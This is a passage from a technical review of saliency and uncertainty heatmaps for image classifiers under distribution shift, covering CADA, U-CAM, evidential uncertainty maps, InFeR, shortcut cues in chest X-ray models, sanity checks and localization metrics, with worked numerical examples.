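The probabilities have to be averaged across passes before taking the entropy. Suppose one pass gives "source" a probability of 95% and another gives it 5%. The average is 50%, so the entropy is 0.69, which reflects the disagreement between the passes. Each pass on its own has an entropy of only 0.20, so averaging the entropies instead gives 0.20 and misses the disagreement. Kurmi and colleagues describe averaging the probabilities first, but their printed formula averages the entropies. If their software follows the formula, its "predictive" uncertainty leaves out the model uncertainty it was meant to add.

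### How CADA weights the features

CADA uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images. A feature extractor, which starts as a network trained on ImageNet, turns each image into features. A classifier uses the source labels to learn to name the object. A discriminator learns to identify the domain. This needs no class labels because the collection each image came from is already known.

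Gradient reversal flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the extractor, so the extractor learns features that make the domains harder to tell apart. If this succeeds, a classifier trained on source features should also work on target features.

CADA adds an attention step. With f for the features and U for the discriminator's uncertainty, it computes:

p = f × (−∂U/∂f)

a = ReLU(p) + c × ReLU(−p)

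w = (1 − U) × softmax(a)

h = f × (1 + w)

The first line resembles HiResCAM before the channels are summed. A positive p means that strengthening the feature would make the discriminator more certain of the domain. The next two lines turn these values into weights, using softmax to give the largest share to the largest value. The last line strengthens the features by those weights, leaving features with zero weight unchanged, and the classifier then trains on h instead of f.

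The second line contains a trap. Kurmi and colleagues describe c as a large number that makes softmax give zero weight to every negative p. This only works if c is large and negative, as an example with three invented values and U = 0.2 shows:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| a, if c = −100 | 2 | 1 | −100 |
| Softmax of a | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| w | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0 |
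| h | 1.58 × f | 1.22 × f | f |

With c = +100, region 3 would have an a of 100 and receive almost all the weight, so the classifier would focus on the region it was supposed to ignore. Patro and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the CADA paper, use nearly the same formula and call the constant a "large negative number". The sign in the CADA paper is therefore probably an error in the description. Kurmi and colleagues released their Lua code, and anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign there.

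The attention can also be very weak. When the values of p are tiny, the softmax values are almost even, and an even spread over a 7×7 grid increases each feature by at most about 2%.

It's also unclear whether the weights apply to regions. In a supplement, Kurmi and colleagues describe a bottleneck layer that reduces the pretrained network's output to 256 numbers before the classifier. If f is the output of that layer, each weight applies to a feature of the whole image, and regions are involved only in drawing the map.

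### What the attention added to accuracy

Kurmi and colleagues tested CADA on two image datasets of everyday objects. Office-31 has 4,110 images in 31 classes from three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam images and digital SLR photographs. Office-Home has about 15,500 images in 65 classes from four domains, including clip art. The table gives average accuracy on target images, in percent.

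| Method | Office-31, AlexNet | Office-31, ResNet-50 | Office-Home, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method compared | 77.1 | 87.7 | 62.8 |
| CADA without attention | 78.0 | 87.2 | not reported |
| CADA, aleatoric certainty | 79.3 | 88.5 | 70.1 |
| CADA, predictive certainty | 80.4 | 89.5 | 70.2 |

These were strong results for 2019, though adaptation methods have improved since. Comparing CADA with and without attention isolates the attention's effect. On Office-31, predictive-certainty attention added 2.3 points with ResNet-50 and 2.4 with AlexNet. The gap on Office-Home is 7.4 points, but it's unclear how much of that comes from the attention because there is no run without it.

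Even the 2.3-point gain doesn't show that the discriminator's certainty is a good guide to where the classifier should concentrate. Any uneven boost to the features might help a little, for example by acting as noise that prevents overfitting. Shuffling the weights within each image would test this, but Kurmi and colleagues didn't include that control in their comparisons. They retrained the AlexNet version with an ordinary classifier in place of the one that estimates its own uncertainty. Average accuracy over four of the Office-31 tasks barely changed (70.5% against 70.7%), so the classifier's uncertainty estimates probably don't explain the gain.

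### A map that follows the domain

Kurmi and colleagues drew the discriminator's certainty map at four points while training a model to adapt from Amazon pictures to webcam images. After 4 epochs, the map highlighted arbitrary spots. After 125, it covered the background, which is the main difference between these two domains. By 535, the extractor had made the backgrounds hard to tell apart, and the map had moved to the object. By 1,300, the object was aligned too, and the map covered leftover regions that Kurmi and colleagues think cannot be aligned because of noise.

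This sequence makes sense if the map shows whatever still distinguishes the two domains. It is hard to explain if the map shows evidence for "mug", because the object is a mug throughout training.

The formulas point the same way. Take a single pass, and let z be the predicted domain's logit minus the other domain's, and q the predicted domain's probability. Differentiating the entropy gives:

−∂H/∂f = z × q × (1 − q) × ∂z/∂f

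Since z, q and 1 − q are the same at every location and never negative, the entropy part of the certainty map is a difference map for the domains, multiplied by a constant. It explains "webcam rather than Amazon" as the difference map for the cow on the beach explains "camel rather than cow". The classes don't appear in it. The constant is close to zero when the discriminator is undecided and when it is almost sure, so the map is faint in both cases.

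Kurmi and colleagues nevertheless observe that the regions where the discriminator is certain during training mostly match the classifier's final map for the correct class. There are several reasons not to lean on this:

- They judged the match by eye, on a handful of images.
- They drew the class maps using the true labels, including those of target images, which a real user wouldn't have.
- The match depends on when one looks, since the certainty map covers the background at 125 epochs and the leftovers at 1,300.
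- CADA trains the classifier with the highlighted features strengthened, so the training itself may have produced the match.

The certainty weights also don't affect the final predictions, because Kurmi and colleagues use them only in training and give the classifier unweighted features at test time. A certainty map of a target image may help explain how training shaped the classifier, but it can't faithfully explain why the classifier labelled that image as it did.

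A domain discriminator can be certain about a region that doesn't help classify the image, and uncertain about one that does. For example, if every target camera prints a timestamp in the corner, the timestamp identifies the domain perfectly but doesn't help identify the animal. A cow's head that looks the same in both domains is excellent evidence for "cow" but doesn't help the discriminator. CADA gives the head no extra weight, although evidence that looks the same in both domains is arguably the safest kind to use on target images.

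### When the object is hardest to align

Kurmi and colleagues argue that an overlap is to be expected. Backgrounds are easy to align, so the discriminator soon can't use them to tell the domains apart. Objects take much longer to align because they vary a great deal between classes and between images. They therefore expect the regions that distinguish the domains to be on the object for most of training, and a classifier that attends to those regions to learn to use the object. Other researchers at the time also thought that some regions transfer better than others. *Transferable Attention for Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019), for example, also objected to aligning whole images.

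The argument is plausible for Office-31, where one domain consists of product pictures, but it would fail on data where the backgrounds are harder to align than the objects. Wildlife camera images are a likely example, because each location has its own vegetation and light while a coyote looks much the same everywhere. X-rays from a new scanner might be another, since the scanner can change the texture of the entire image while the sign of disease occupies a small patch.

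Shortcuts are more worrying. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier has to adapt to images of cows on beaches. Grass helps it classify source images, so the classification loss pushes the extractor to keep its grass features, while the discriminator's reversed signal pushes it to remove them. If the classification loss has the stronger effect, grass still distinguishes the domains, and CADA strengthens the features that will mislead the classifier on beach images.

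A change in class frequencies can cause problems even if the map highlights the object. If cows are common in the target data and rare in the source data, the presence of a cow is evidence that an image is from the target domain. The discriminator's certainty then reflects how common cows are in each domain, and the extractor can only remove that cue by making the features of cows harder to distinguish from those of other classes.

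### Certainty about the answer

A more natural choice is to map the certainty of the classifier itself. Kurmi and colleagues do this in their supplement, comparing the trained classifier's certainty and uncertainty maps with its class activation maps. For correct predictions, the class activation map resembled the certainty map when uncertainty was low and the uncertainty map when it was high. In their one example of a wrong prediction, the certainty map resembled the class activation map for the true class.

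They conclude that certainty maps are more reliable than class activation maps. But in the uncertain cases, the map for the true class resembled the uncertainty map when the prediction was right and the certainty map when it was wrong. Without a label, a user doesn't know whether the prediction is right, so they can't tell which map to trust. A class map that highlights an uncertain region may also be faithful, because a network's prediction can depend on a region that makes the prediction uncertain.

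*U-CAM* (2019) uses the uncertainty of a model's answers in training. The task is visual question answering, in which the model receives a photograph and a question such as "Who is on the boat?" and picks an answer from a fixed list. The model has an attention mask, a grid of weights that controls how much each part of the photograph contributes to the answer. The training is meant to shift this mask towards regions that make the model more certain of its answer.

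In the longer account by Patro and colleagues, U-CAM multiplies the gradient of the classification loss by the negative gradient of an uncertainty loss. It then suppresses negative products, applies a softmax-like normalization and adds the result to the gradient that trains the model. Unlike CADA, which changes the features that the classifier receives, U-CAM changes the training signal.

This formula also has a problem with its signs. Both losses fall as a helpful region's features grow, so both gradients are negative. Their product is positive, but the extra minus sign makes it negative, so U-CAM suppresses the region. The formula does what Patro and colleagues describe only if the first gradient is of the correct answer's score instead of its loss.

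Both losses also require the correct answer. For an unlabelled target image, the obvious substitute is the model's prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the map shows what would make the model more certain of it.

To validate the method, Patro and colleagues compared the attention masks with maps from people who had uncovered parts of a blurred photograph to answer the same questions. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the regions, rose from 0.279 for the original model to 0.334 for U-CAM. Between two people's maps, it was 0.623. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.5%.

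These are real improvements, but the correlation measures how plausible the masks are, and it isn't a demanding test of that. Patro and colleagues mention a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people look regardless of the task. It scored 0.49, well above U-CAM, without using the question. The test also evaluates the attention mask after training, so it doesn't check whether the certainty map identifies the regions that make the model certain.

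Patro and colleagues offer better evidence for the uncertainty score behind the map. They ran 25 passes on each of 20,000 images and found that the model was usually uncertain when its answer was wrong. But they used standard benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that this relationship holds under distribution shift.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A classifier may give "cat" and "dog" 50% each because it found nothing resembling either animal, or because it found strong signs of both. The softmax probabilities are the same either way. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty activation maps to distinguish the two cases.

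Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence e(k) for each class, which is zero or more. With K classes, let S be the total evidence plus K. Then:

belief(k) = e(k) / S and vacuity = K / S

Vacuity measures missing evidence, and the vacuity and beliefs always add up to 1. With two classes and no evidence, S is 2 and vacuity is 1. With 9 units of evidence for each class, S is 20, so vacuity drops to 0.1 and each class has a belief of 0.45. Each class has a probability of 50% in both cases. Jeong and colleagues call the conflict in the second case dissonance.

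To turn these numbers into maps, they draw a heatmap for every class and scale it from 0 to 1. They mostly use FullGrad, a method that accounts for a network's whole output by including the contributions of its bias terms. Let G(k) be the scaled map for class k. The vacuity map is:

vacuity at a location = 1 − Σₖ belief(k) × G(k)

The dissonance map compares every pair of classes whose beliefs are both above 0.1. At each location, it multiplies the similarity of the two classes' map values by the average of those values and by the pair's average belief. The first two factors simplify to the smaller of the two map values, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So the map is bright only where both classes in a pair have high map values.

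The cow on the beach shows what this means in practice. Treat the invented contributions from that example as evidence, so that "cow" has 5 units and "camel" has 9. The beliefs are then 0.31 and 0.56, and vacuity is 0.13. Dividing each class's map by its peak gives these results:

| Region | Adds to "cow" | Adds to "camel" | Vacuity map | Dissonance map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's body | 2 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
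| Sand | 0 | 5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Sky | 3 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The sand determined the choice between the classes, but dissonance is zero there and highest in the sky, which had no effect on the choice. In this photograph, evidence from the cow's body conflicts with evidence from the sand, and a map that only detects conflicting evidence at the same pixel will largely miss this.

One of Jeong and colleagues' own images, of a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty, has the same structure. The classifier has classes for "parachute" and "church" but none for statues. Belief was 0.47 for "parachute", apparently because of the parachutist, and 0.33 for "church", apparently because of the statue. Jeong and colleagues describe the conflict as localized to the two objects, but they also report that the two class maps overlap little, so their formula should give low values on both objects.

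The same image shows that vacuity, which measures missing evidence, can be low even for an object from a new class. The statue belongs to none of the classifier's categories, but the classifier treated it as moderately good evidence for a church, with a vacuity of only 0.21 and a dissonance of 0.65.

The vacuity map has a simpler problem, which is that a region that contributes to no class always gets a value of 1, however confident the classifier is. In the table, every region has a vacuity of at least 0.35, although the whole image has a vacuity of 0.13. When one class has nearly all the belief, the vacuity map is roughly that class's map with the colors inverted, so a patch of plain wall will look like "missing evidence" even in a photograph the network classifies easily. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation, that they spread beliefs computed from the whole image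 over its locations. They suggest segmenting the image and running the network on each piece, which would take about 50 passes for 50 pieces.

Their main validation was to remove pixels in order of each map's values, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and compare how far belief fell. They expected removing high-vacuity pixels to raise belief. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the average fall using FullGrad was 0.13 when high-vacuity pixels were removed first and 0.54 when low-vacuity pixels were. Removing the supposed sources of uncertainty therefore lowered belief less but didn't raise it, and an inverted class map would produce the same pattern.

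The choice of images weakens the test further. Jeong and colleagues used up to 200 correctly classified images per class, picking those with the highest belief, which have the least uncertainty to locate. Only five of the MNIST images and 33 of the brain scans in an Alzheimer's diagnosis dataset had any dissonance.

They also tested distribution shift directly by rotating a handwritten 9 from 0° to 180°. Vacuity stayed high throughout, and dissonance peaked at small angles and again at large ones. Because vacuity was already high for the upright 9, it was not very useful for detecting the rotation. The network had also been trained to be maximally uncertain about randomly rotated images, so rotation was not a new kind of shift for it.

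### Mapping what is unfamiliar

*VOICE* (2024), an add-on for gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM, maps another kind of uncertainty, that of the explanation itself. It treats a large overlap between an explanation and its uncertainty as a reason to distrust the explanation.

Under distribution shift, a map of what makes an image unfamiliar may be more useful. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) built one for a robot that steers by camera. They retrained its network so that the internal code for a familiar image stays close to a standard bell curve. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code is from that curve, then serves as an out-of-distribution score, in the broad sense of the term. They applied ordinary Grad-CAM to this score instead of a logit, so the map highlights regions that make the image look unfamiliar to the network.

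Like CADA's discriminator, this score concerns how an image differs from the source data. Wang and colleagues use the map to show this difference and do not claim that it shows evidence for a decision. Unlike a domain discriminator, their method needs no target images in training.

To test InFeR's map, the researchers collected 180 ten-second recordings, half of which ended in a failure such as a blocked path, a blacked-out camera or a person stepping close to the robot. For each failure, they marked which of the left, middle and right thirds of the image contained the cause, then checked whether the map's values picked out the same thirds. InFeR's maps did this better than maps from networks trained only to reconstruct images. In one example, InFeR's map highlighted a closed door in the robot's way, while a reconstruction network's map highlighted the texture of the floor.

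The second test was whether the robot could use the map. After detecting a problem, the robot turned away from the highlighted side or backed up. A "blind" version detected problems in the same way but chose its recovery moves at random. Each version detected 18 of 20 people or objects that suddenly appeared at close range. The robot with the map recovered from 17 of them and the blind version from 11. In 20 trials with cluttered spots that the robot could back out of, the success rate was 75% with the map and 55% for the blind version. Some of the failures with the map happened because stray highlights steered the robot back into the clutter.

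This is stronger evidence than a match judged by eye, because the two robots differed only in whether they used the map. It shows that the map usually identifies the correct side of the image, which is all the robot needed. It doesn't show that the map is accurate within that third, or that the highlighted region influenced the robot's steering before the failure.

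## Deciding whether the map or the model has gone wrong

When a classifier's map leaves the object on a target image, there are four likely causes. The model may really be using other evidence, the map may explain a class that the model wrongly predicted, the map may misreport the model, or scaling may have magnified evidence that is very weak. Each has its own check, and none of the checks needs a label:

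| Possible cause | Check | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling has magnified weak evidence | Read the unscaled map and the logits | A peak far below those of source images |
| The map explains a wrongly predicted class | Draw maps for the top few classes, and the difference between the top two | Another leading class whose map is on the object |
| The model uses other evidence | Replace the highlighted region and recompute the logits | A change about as large as the difference map predicts |
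| The map misreports the model | Make the same replacement | Little change, or an equal change from replacing a dark region |

Several causes can apply at once. For example, the camel map for the cow on the beach is faithful, and it also explains a wrongly predicted class. Reading raw values and drawing extra maps takes seconds, so it makes sense to start there. But both checks rely on the map being faithful, and only replacing part of the image tests whether the map matches the model's behavior.

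### Reading raw values and drawing more maps

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) shows how much the quick checks can reveal. Thakur, Li and Stamp trained five detectors on human art and images from two older generators, then tested them on images from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One detector, ConvNeXt-Base, missed 2.8% of AI images from the older generators and 44% of those from the newer one. Its Grad-CAM map for "AI" usually covered faces, outlines or textured areas near the main subject when it detected an AI image, but showed small, faint spots near the edges when it missed one.

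The map for "human" suggests that the detector had not started to rely on the edges. For one missed picture of a dog, this map was stronger than the "AI" map and covered the dog and the foreground. The detector has a single logit, which is high for AI and low for human. Reversing its sign reverses every channel weight, so the "human" map consists of exactly the cells that ReLU removed from the "AI" map. The "AI" map showed only spots at the edge because those were the only cells that still counted towards "AI".

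The detector's scores also suggest that the evidence for "AI" was weaker but still present. A random image from the new generator scored higher than a random human artwork 93% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the AI images the detector missed.

The contrast between the maps partly results from how Thakur and colleagues chose the images. In each art style, they took the correctly detected AI image with the highest AI probability and the missed one with the lowest. When the score is very low, there is usually little evidence for "AI" for the map to show. They treat the maps as qualitative. Editing the dog and recomputing the logit would show whether the dog pushed the score towards "human".

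### Replacing the highlighted region

An edit is most informative when we can compare its effect with a prediction. For a network with average pooling, we can sum the difference map over the region and divide by the number of cells in the whole map to predict how much of the top class's lead the region should account for.

In the cow photograph, the sand adds 5 to the logit lead of "camel" over "cow", which is 4 overall. Removing the sand's contribution should put "cow" ahead by 1 and cut the probability of "camel" from 98% to 27%. If the lead stays close to 4, the sand was not the reason for the prediction. It's better to track the logits than the probabilities, because halving a lead from 12 to 6 only lowers the probability from 99.999% to 99.8%.

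The choice of replacement matters too. A grey block is unlike anything in the source data, so the classifier may react to the block itself. Grass looks more natural but may be evidence for "cow". Two controls help here:

- Paste in sand from a different photograph. If sand is the cue, this should change little, so a large change must come from the pasting.
- Replace a region of the same size that the map leaves dark. If this changes the lead just as much, the map has not picked out anything special.

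Deletion curves extend the same idea by removing pixels in the order that a map ranks them.

In a ResNet, the map divides the logit exactly among the cells. So if the edit's effect doesn't match a raw difference map, the highlighted cells probably depend on pixels outside the blocks drawn beneath them, which a wider edit would reveal. In a VGG-like network, the mismatch could also come from Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients.

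### Pneumonia classifiers that recognized the hospital

In one well-documented case, a model trained on chest X-rays did use other evidence. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, collected 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

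A DenseNet-121 network was trained to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The same network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. The pooled figure is higher because most pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and most healthy patients from NIH, so a network can rank many pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients solely by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

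To check whether an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. The network was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. They drew its class activation maps for 100 NIH X-rays, applying softmax to the three hospitals' values at each of the 49 cells. On average, 36 cells each identified NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially predictive, and some maps highlighted a metal token technicians place in the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

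To make the token stand out, they subtracted the other two hospitals' values from the NIH value at each cell, then subtracted the map's mean. This helps find the strongest local cue but hides evidence spread evenly over the image. Someone who saw only these maps might think that cropping out the token would solve the problem, even though most of the image would still reveal the hospital.

The maps explain the hospital network, so they show that the cue was available but don't prove that the pneumonia classifier used it. Zech and colleagues proved that in an experiment without maps. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

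| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC on Indiana X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did as well in Indiana as on familiar data. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on familiar data and the more its performance dropped in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the difference in performance between familiar and Indiana data was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

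This is strong evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue, but it doesn't show which visible sign of the hospital they used. Covering the token and checking whether the pneumonia logit changes would test one candidate.

Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

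### The same problem in COVID-19 classifiers

Some early COVID-19 classifiers had a worse version of this problem, because researchers took all their positive X-rays from one dataset and all their negative ones from another. A model could then get every training label right by recognizing which dataset an image came from. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington reproduced this set-up, according to their department (Allen School, 2021). Their networks did well on held-out images from the original data, but accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals.

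The team's heatmaps highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm, either along with the lungs or instead of them. They also used image-generating networks to find which features mattered. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* adds that they audited hundreds of models, because chance differences in training can produce different models.

The drop in accuracy at new hospitals confirmed independently of the maps that something was wrong, though a drop alone can't show which cue caused it. The team expected a second dataset, drawn from a single region, to have fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it lost accuracy in the same way. Janizek warned that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, with the problems becoming clear only over many images. The same caution applies to the four-cause diagnosis, since editing one photograph can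 explain a single prediction without establishing what the model usually does.

### When the map stays on the object

A map that stays on the object is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. *CheXpedition* (2020), a study of how chest X-ray classifiers generalize, concluded from its class activation maps that the model was using clinically relevant information rather than shortcuts. Maps alone cannot support that conclusion, because a prediction can depend on something else in at least three ways while the map covers the right place.

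The object may contribute equally to both leading classes, as the sky did in the cow photograph. If an animal adds 6 to the scores for both "cow" and "camel", and the sand adds 3 to "camel" only, the camel map is brightest on the animal. But the sand accounts for all of camel's lead, so it would be the only bright region in a difference map.

The highlighted cells may also depend on pixels around the object, since their receptive fields extend beyond it. A difference map has the same problem because it uses the same cells. Replacing the surroundings while keeping the object tests for this dependence. If the logits change by much more than the background cells contribute in the map, the cells over the object were carrying information from outside it.

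Finally, the cue may cover the whole image, including the object. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues with "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If a sharpness detective can separate the COVID-positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, then a model could use sharpness as a shortcut there. This method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

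A classifier that uses sharpness could easily produce a map centred on the lungs, which contain plenty of fine detail. The map would show accurately where the evidence was, but a heatmap cannot show what kind of evidence it was. One test is to blur or sharpen the whole image slightly, or change its contrast, and check whether the logits move more than they should for a change that leaves the disease visible.

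Recent results from real hospitals suggest that a well-placed map is weak evidence that a detection is correct. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* measures how strongly each map concentrates on the chest by dividing the share of the map inside the chest region by the share of the image that region covers. An evenly spread map scores 1. The study used a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH data, and about half or more of its detections were false at each site. Even so, its maps had median scores between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false detections.

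At NIH, a correct detection had a more concentrated map than a false one 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. At two hospitals in Vietnam, the figure was 62%. Much of this difference probably comes from which diseases the model detected at each site, since map concentration only weakly separated correct from false detections within a single disease. The study does not show that the false detections came from shortcuts. A model can also mistake a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumor, in which case the map correctly highlights the lung.

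### What the randomization check can rule out

Researchers often cite one general test as evidence that Grad-CAM reflects what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains a trained network should change if the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output layer to the first layer, and redrew the maps at each step.

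Grad-CAM's maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same even when no learned weights remained. Guided Backpropagation traces only positive signals back to the pixels. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's maps by Guided Backpropagation's, also stayed almost the same. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM behave much like edge detectors, which can outline a bird without any model.

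In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what the classes look like. Grad-CAM's maps also changed in this test, becoming more fragmented.

These tests are good at detecting methods whose maps don't depend on the model. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes passing them as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. In a ResNet, randomizing the last layer replaces the class weights from which Grad-CAM builds its map, so the map changes almost by definition. Passing the test doesn't show whether a highlighted cell matches the pixels beneath it.

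In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise would pass the randomization test when maps are compared by structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look. SSIM depends on how the two maps vary together, and two unrelated noise maps don't, so they score near zero, the best possible result. On the same measure, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomization stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's pass therefore rests on how its maps look and on other measures.

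Failing the check isn't conclusive either. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that a partly randomized model may still make meaningful predictions, and that it would then be unfair to blame the explanation for not changing. Binder and colleagues found this in ResNet-34, where skip connections copy activations past each block of layers. After they randomized a layer near the end, the logits still correlated with the originals, and the heatmaps barely changed.

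They also found that the randomization check can rank methods in the opposite order to tests that hide parts of the image. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomization check, but it predicted how hiding regions would change the model's output much better than plain gradients did.

The check has a more basic limit under distribution shift because it compares two models on the same image, when we need to compare how one model behaves on source and target images. Repeating it on target images would show that the target maps depend on the model's weights, but those maps could still be wrong.

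In the hospital study, for example, both classifiers passed the randomization test. After the researchers randomized the final layer, the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Yet the transformer's maps were spread almost evenly over the image. Their concentration on the chest correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.22) with that of maps from two other explanation methods, which agreed with each other fairly well (0.51 to 0.62).

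### Maps that look right from the wrong model

A model with no relevant training can also produce a map that looks convincing to people who inspect it by eye. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) generated explanations from four models for images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. One model had been trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the other three on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet.

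The maps looked alike, but their pixel rankings mostly differed. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as an image fades in from black, had an SSIM of 0.67 and a rank correlation of −0.002 between the clothing and ImageNet models. VarGrad, which measures how gradients vary when noise is added, had an SSIM of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.03 between the same two models. The rankings agreed somewhat for a few methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, which had a rank correlation of 0.51 between the clothing and digit models.

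Much of the resemblance probably arises because the clothes sit on an empty background and many of these methods reproduce the outline of whatever is in the image. The 15 methods tested did not include Grad-CAM, whose grid is too coarse to trace a sleeve, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. The warning about judging by eye still holds, because a tidy map on an unfamiliar image is weak evidence that the model has learned anything relevant to it.

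Heatmaps were better at revealing a planted shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present, which showed, without using a heatmap, that it had learned to rely on the background. For all 15 heatmap methods, the heatmaps of animals on these backgrounds closely resembled those of the backgrounds alone, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.78 and 0.98.

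In one study, 54 participants each played a quality tester at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on image backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

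The testers were much firmer in rejecting models with mislabelled training data, a randomized top layer, or the task of classifying breeds they had never seen. They mostly judged these models by the predicted labels, which they could see were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to dog breeds, and that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. For example, a tester who can't recognize a wrong diagnosis on an X-ray has to rely on the map.

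## Scoring maps against annotated regions and planted cues

People who judge maps by eye often disagree, and they can't measure how much worse a map gets on images from a new scanner. Scoring the map against a marked region gives a number, but its meaning depends on the region. An outline of the object shows where a person would look. A cue that researchers planted in the images can show what the model used, provided they first confirm that the model uses it.

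### Four scores for one map

Suppose an image has 16 cells and a cow covers the middle four, shown in bold. After scaling, the map has these values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | **0.6** | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its peak is inside the annotated region. A method's score is its share of hits. Some software allows a margin of error. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) used a library with a default tolerance of 15 pixels around the region, which makes the target almost six times as large for an object 20 pixels square.

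Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much a map's highlighted region overlaps the object. A threshold determines which cells are highlighted, and IoU is the number of cells in both the region and the object divided by the number in either. At a threshold of 0.5, the map highlights four cells, including three of the cow's four. Five cells are in the region or the object, so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. It would be 0.8 at a threshold of 0.25 and only 0.2 at 0.75, so choosing the threshold after seeing the results could make a map look good or bad.

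The share of heat inside the mask needs no threshold. The cow's cells add up to 2.4 and the whole map to 4.8, so the share is 0.5. *Score-CAM* (2019) uses this score with boxes instead of masks and calls it an energy-based pointing game.

Pixel average precision (PxAP) covers every threshold at once. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) proposed it for datasets with object masks. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are on the object, and recall is the share of the object's cells that the map highlights. As the threshold falls, the map highlights more cells:

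| Threshold | Cells highlighted | On the cow | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1 |

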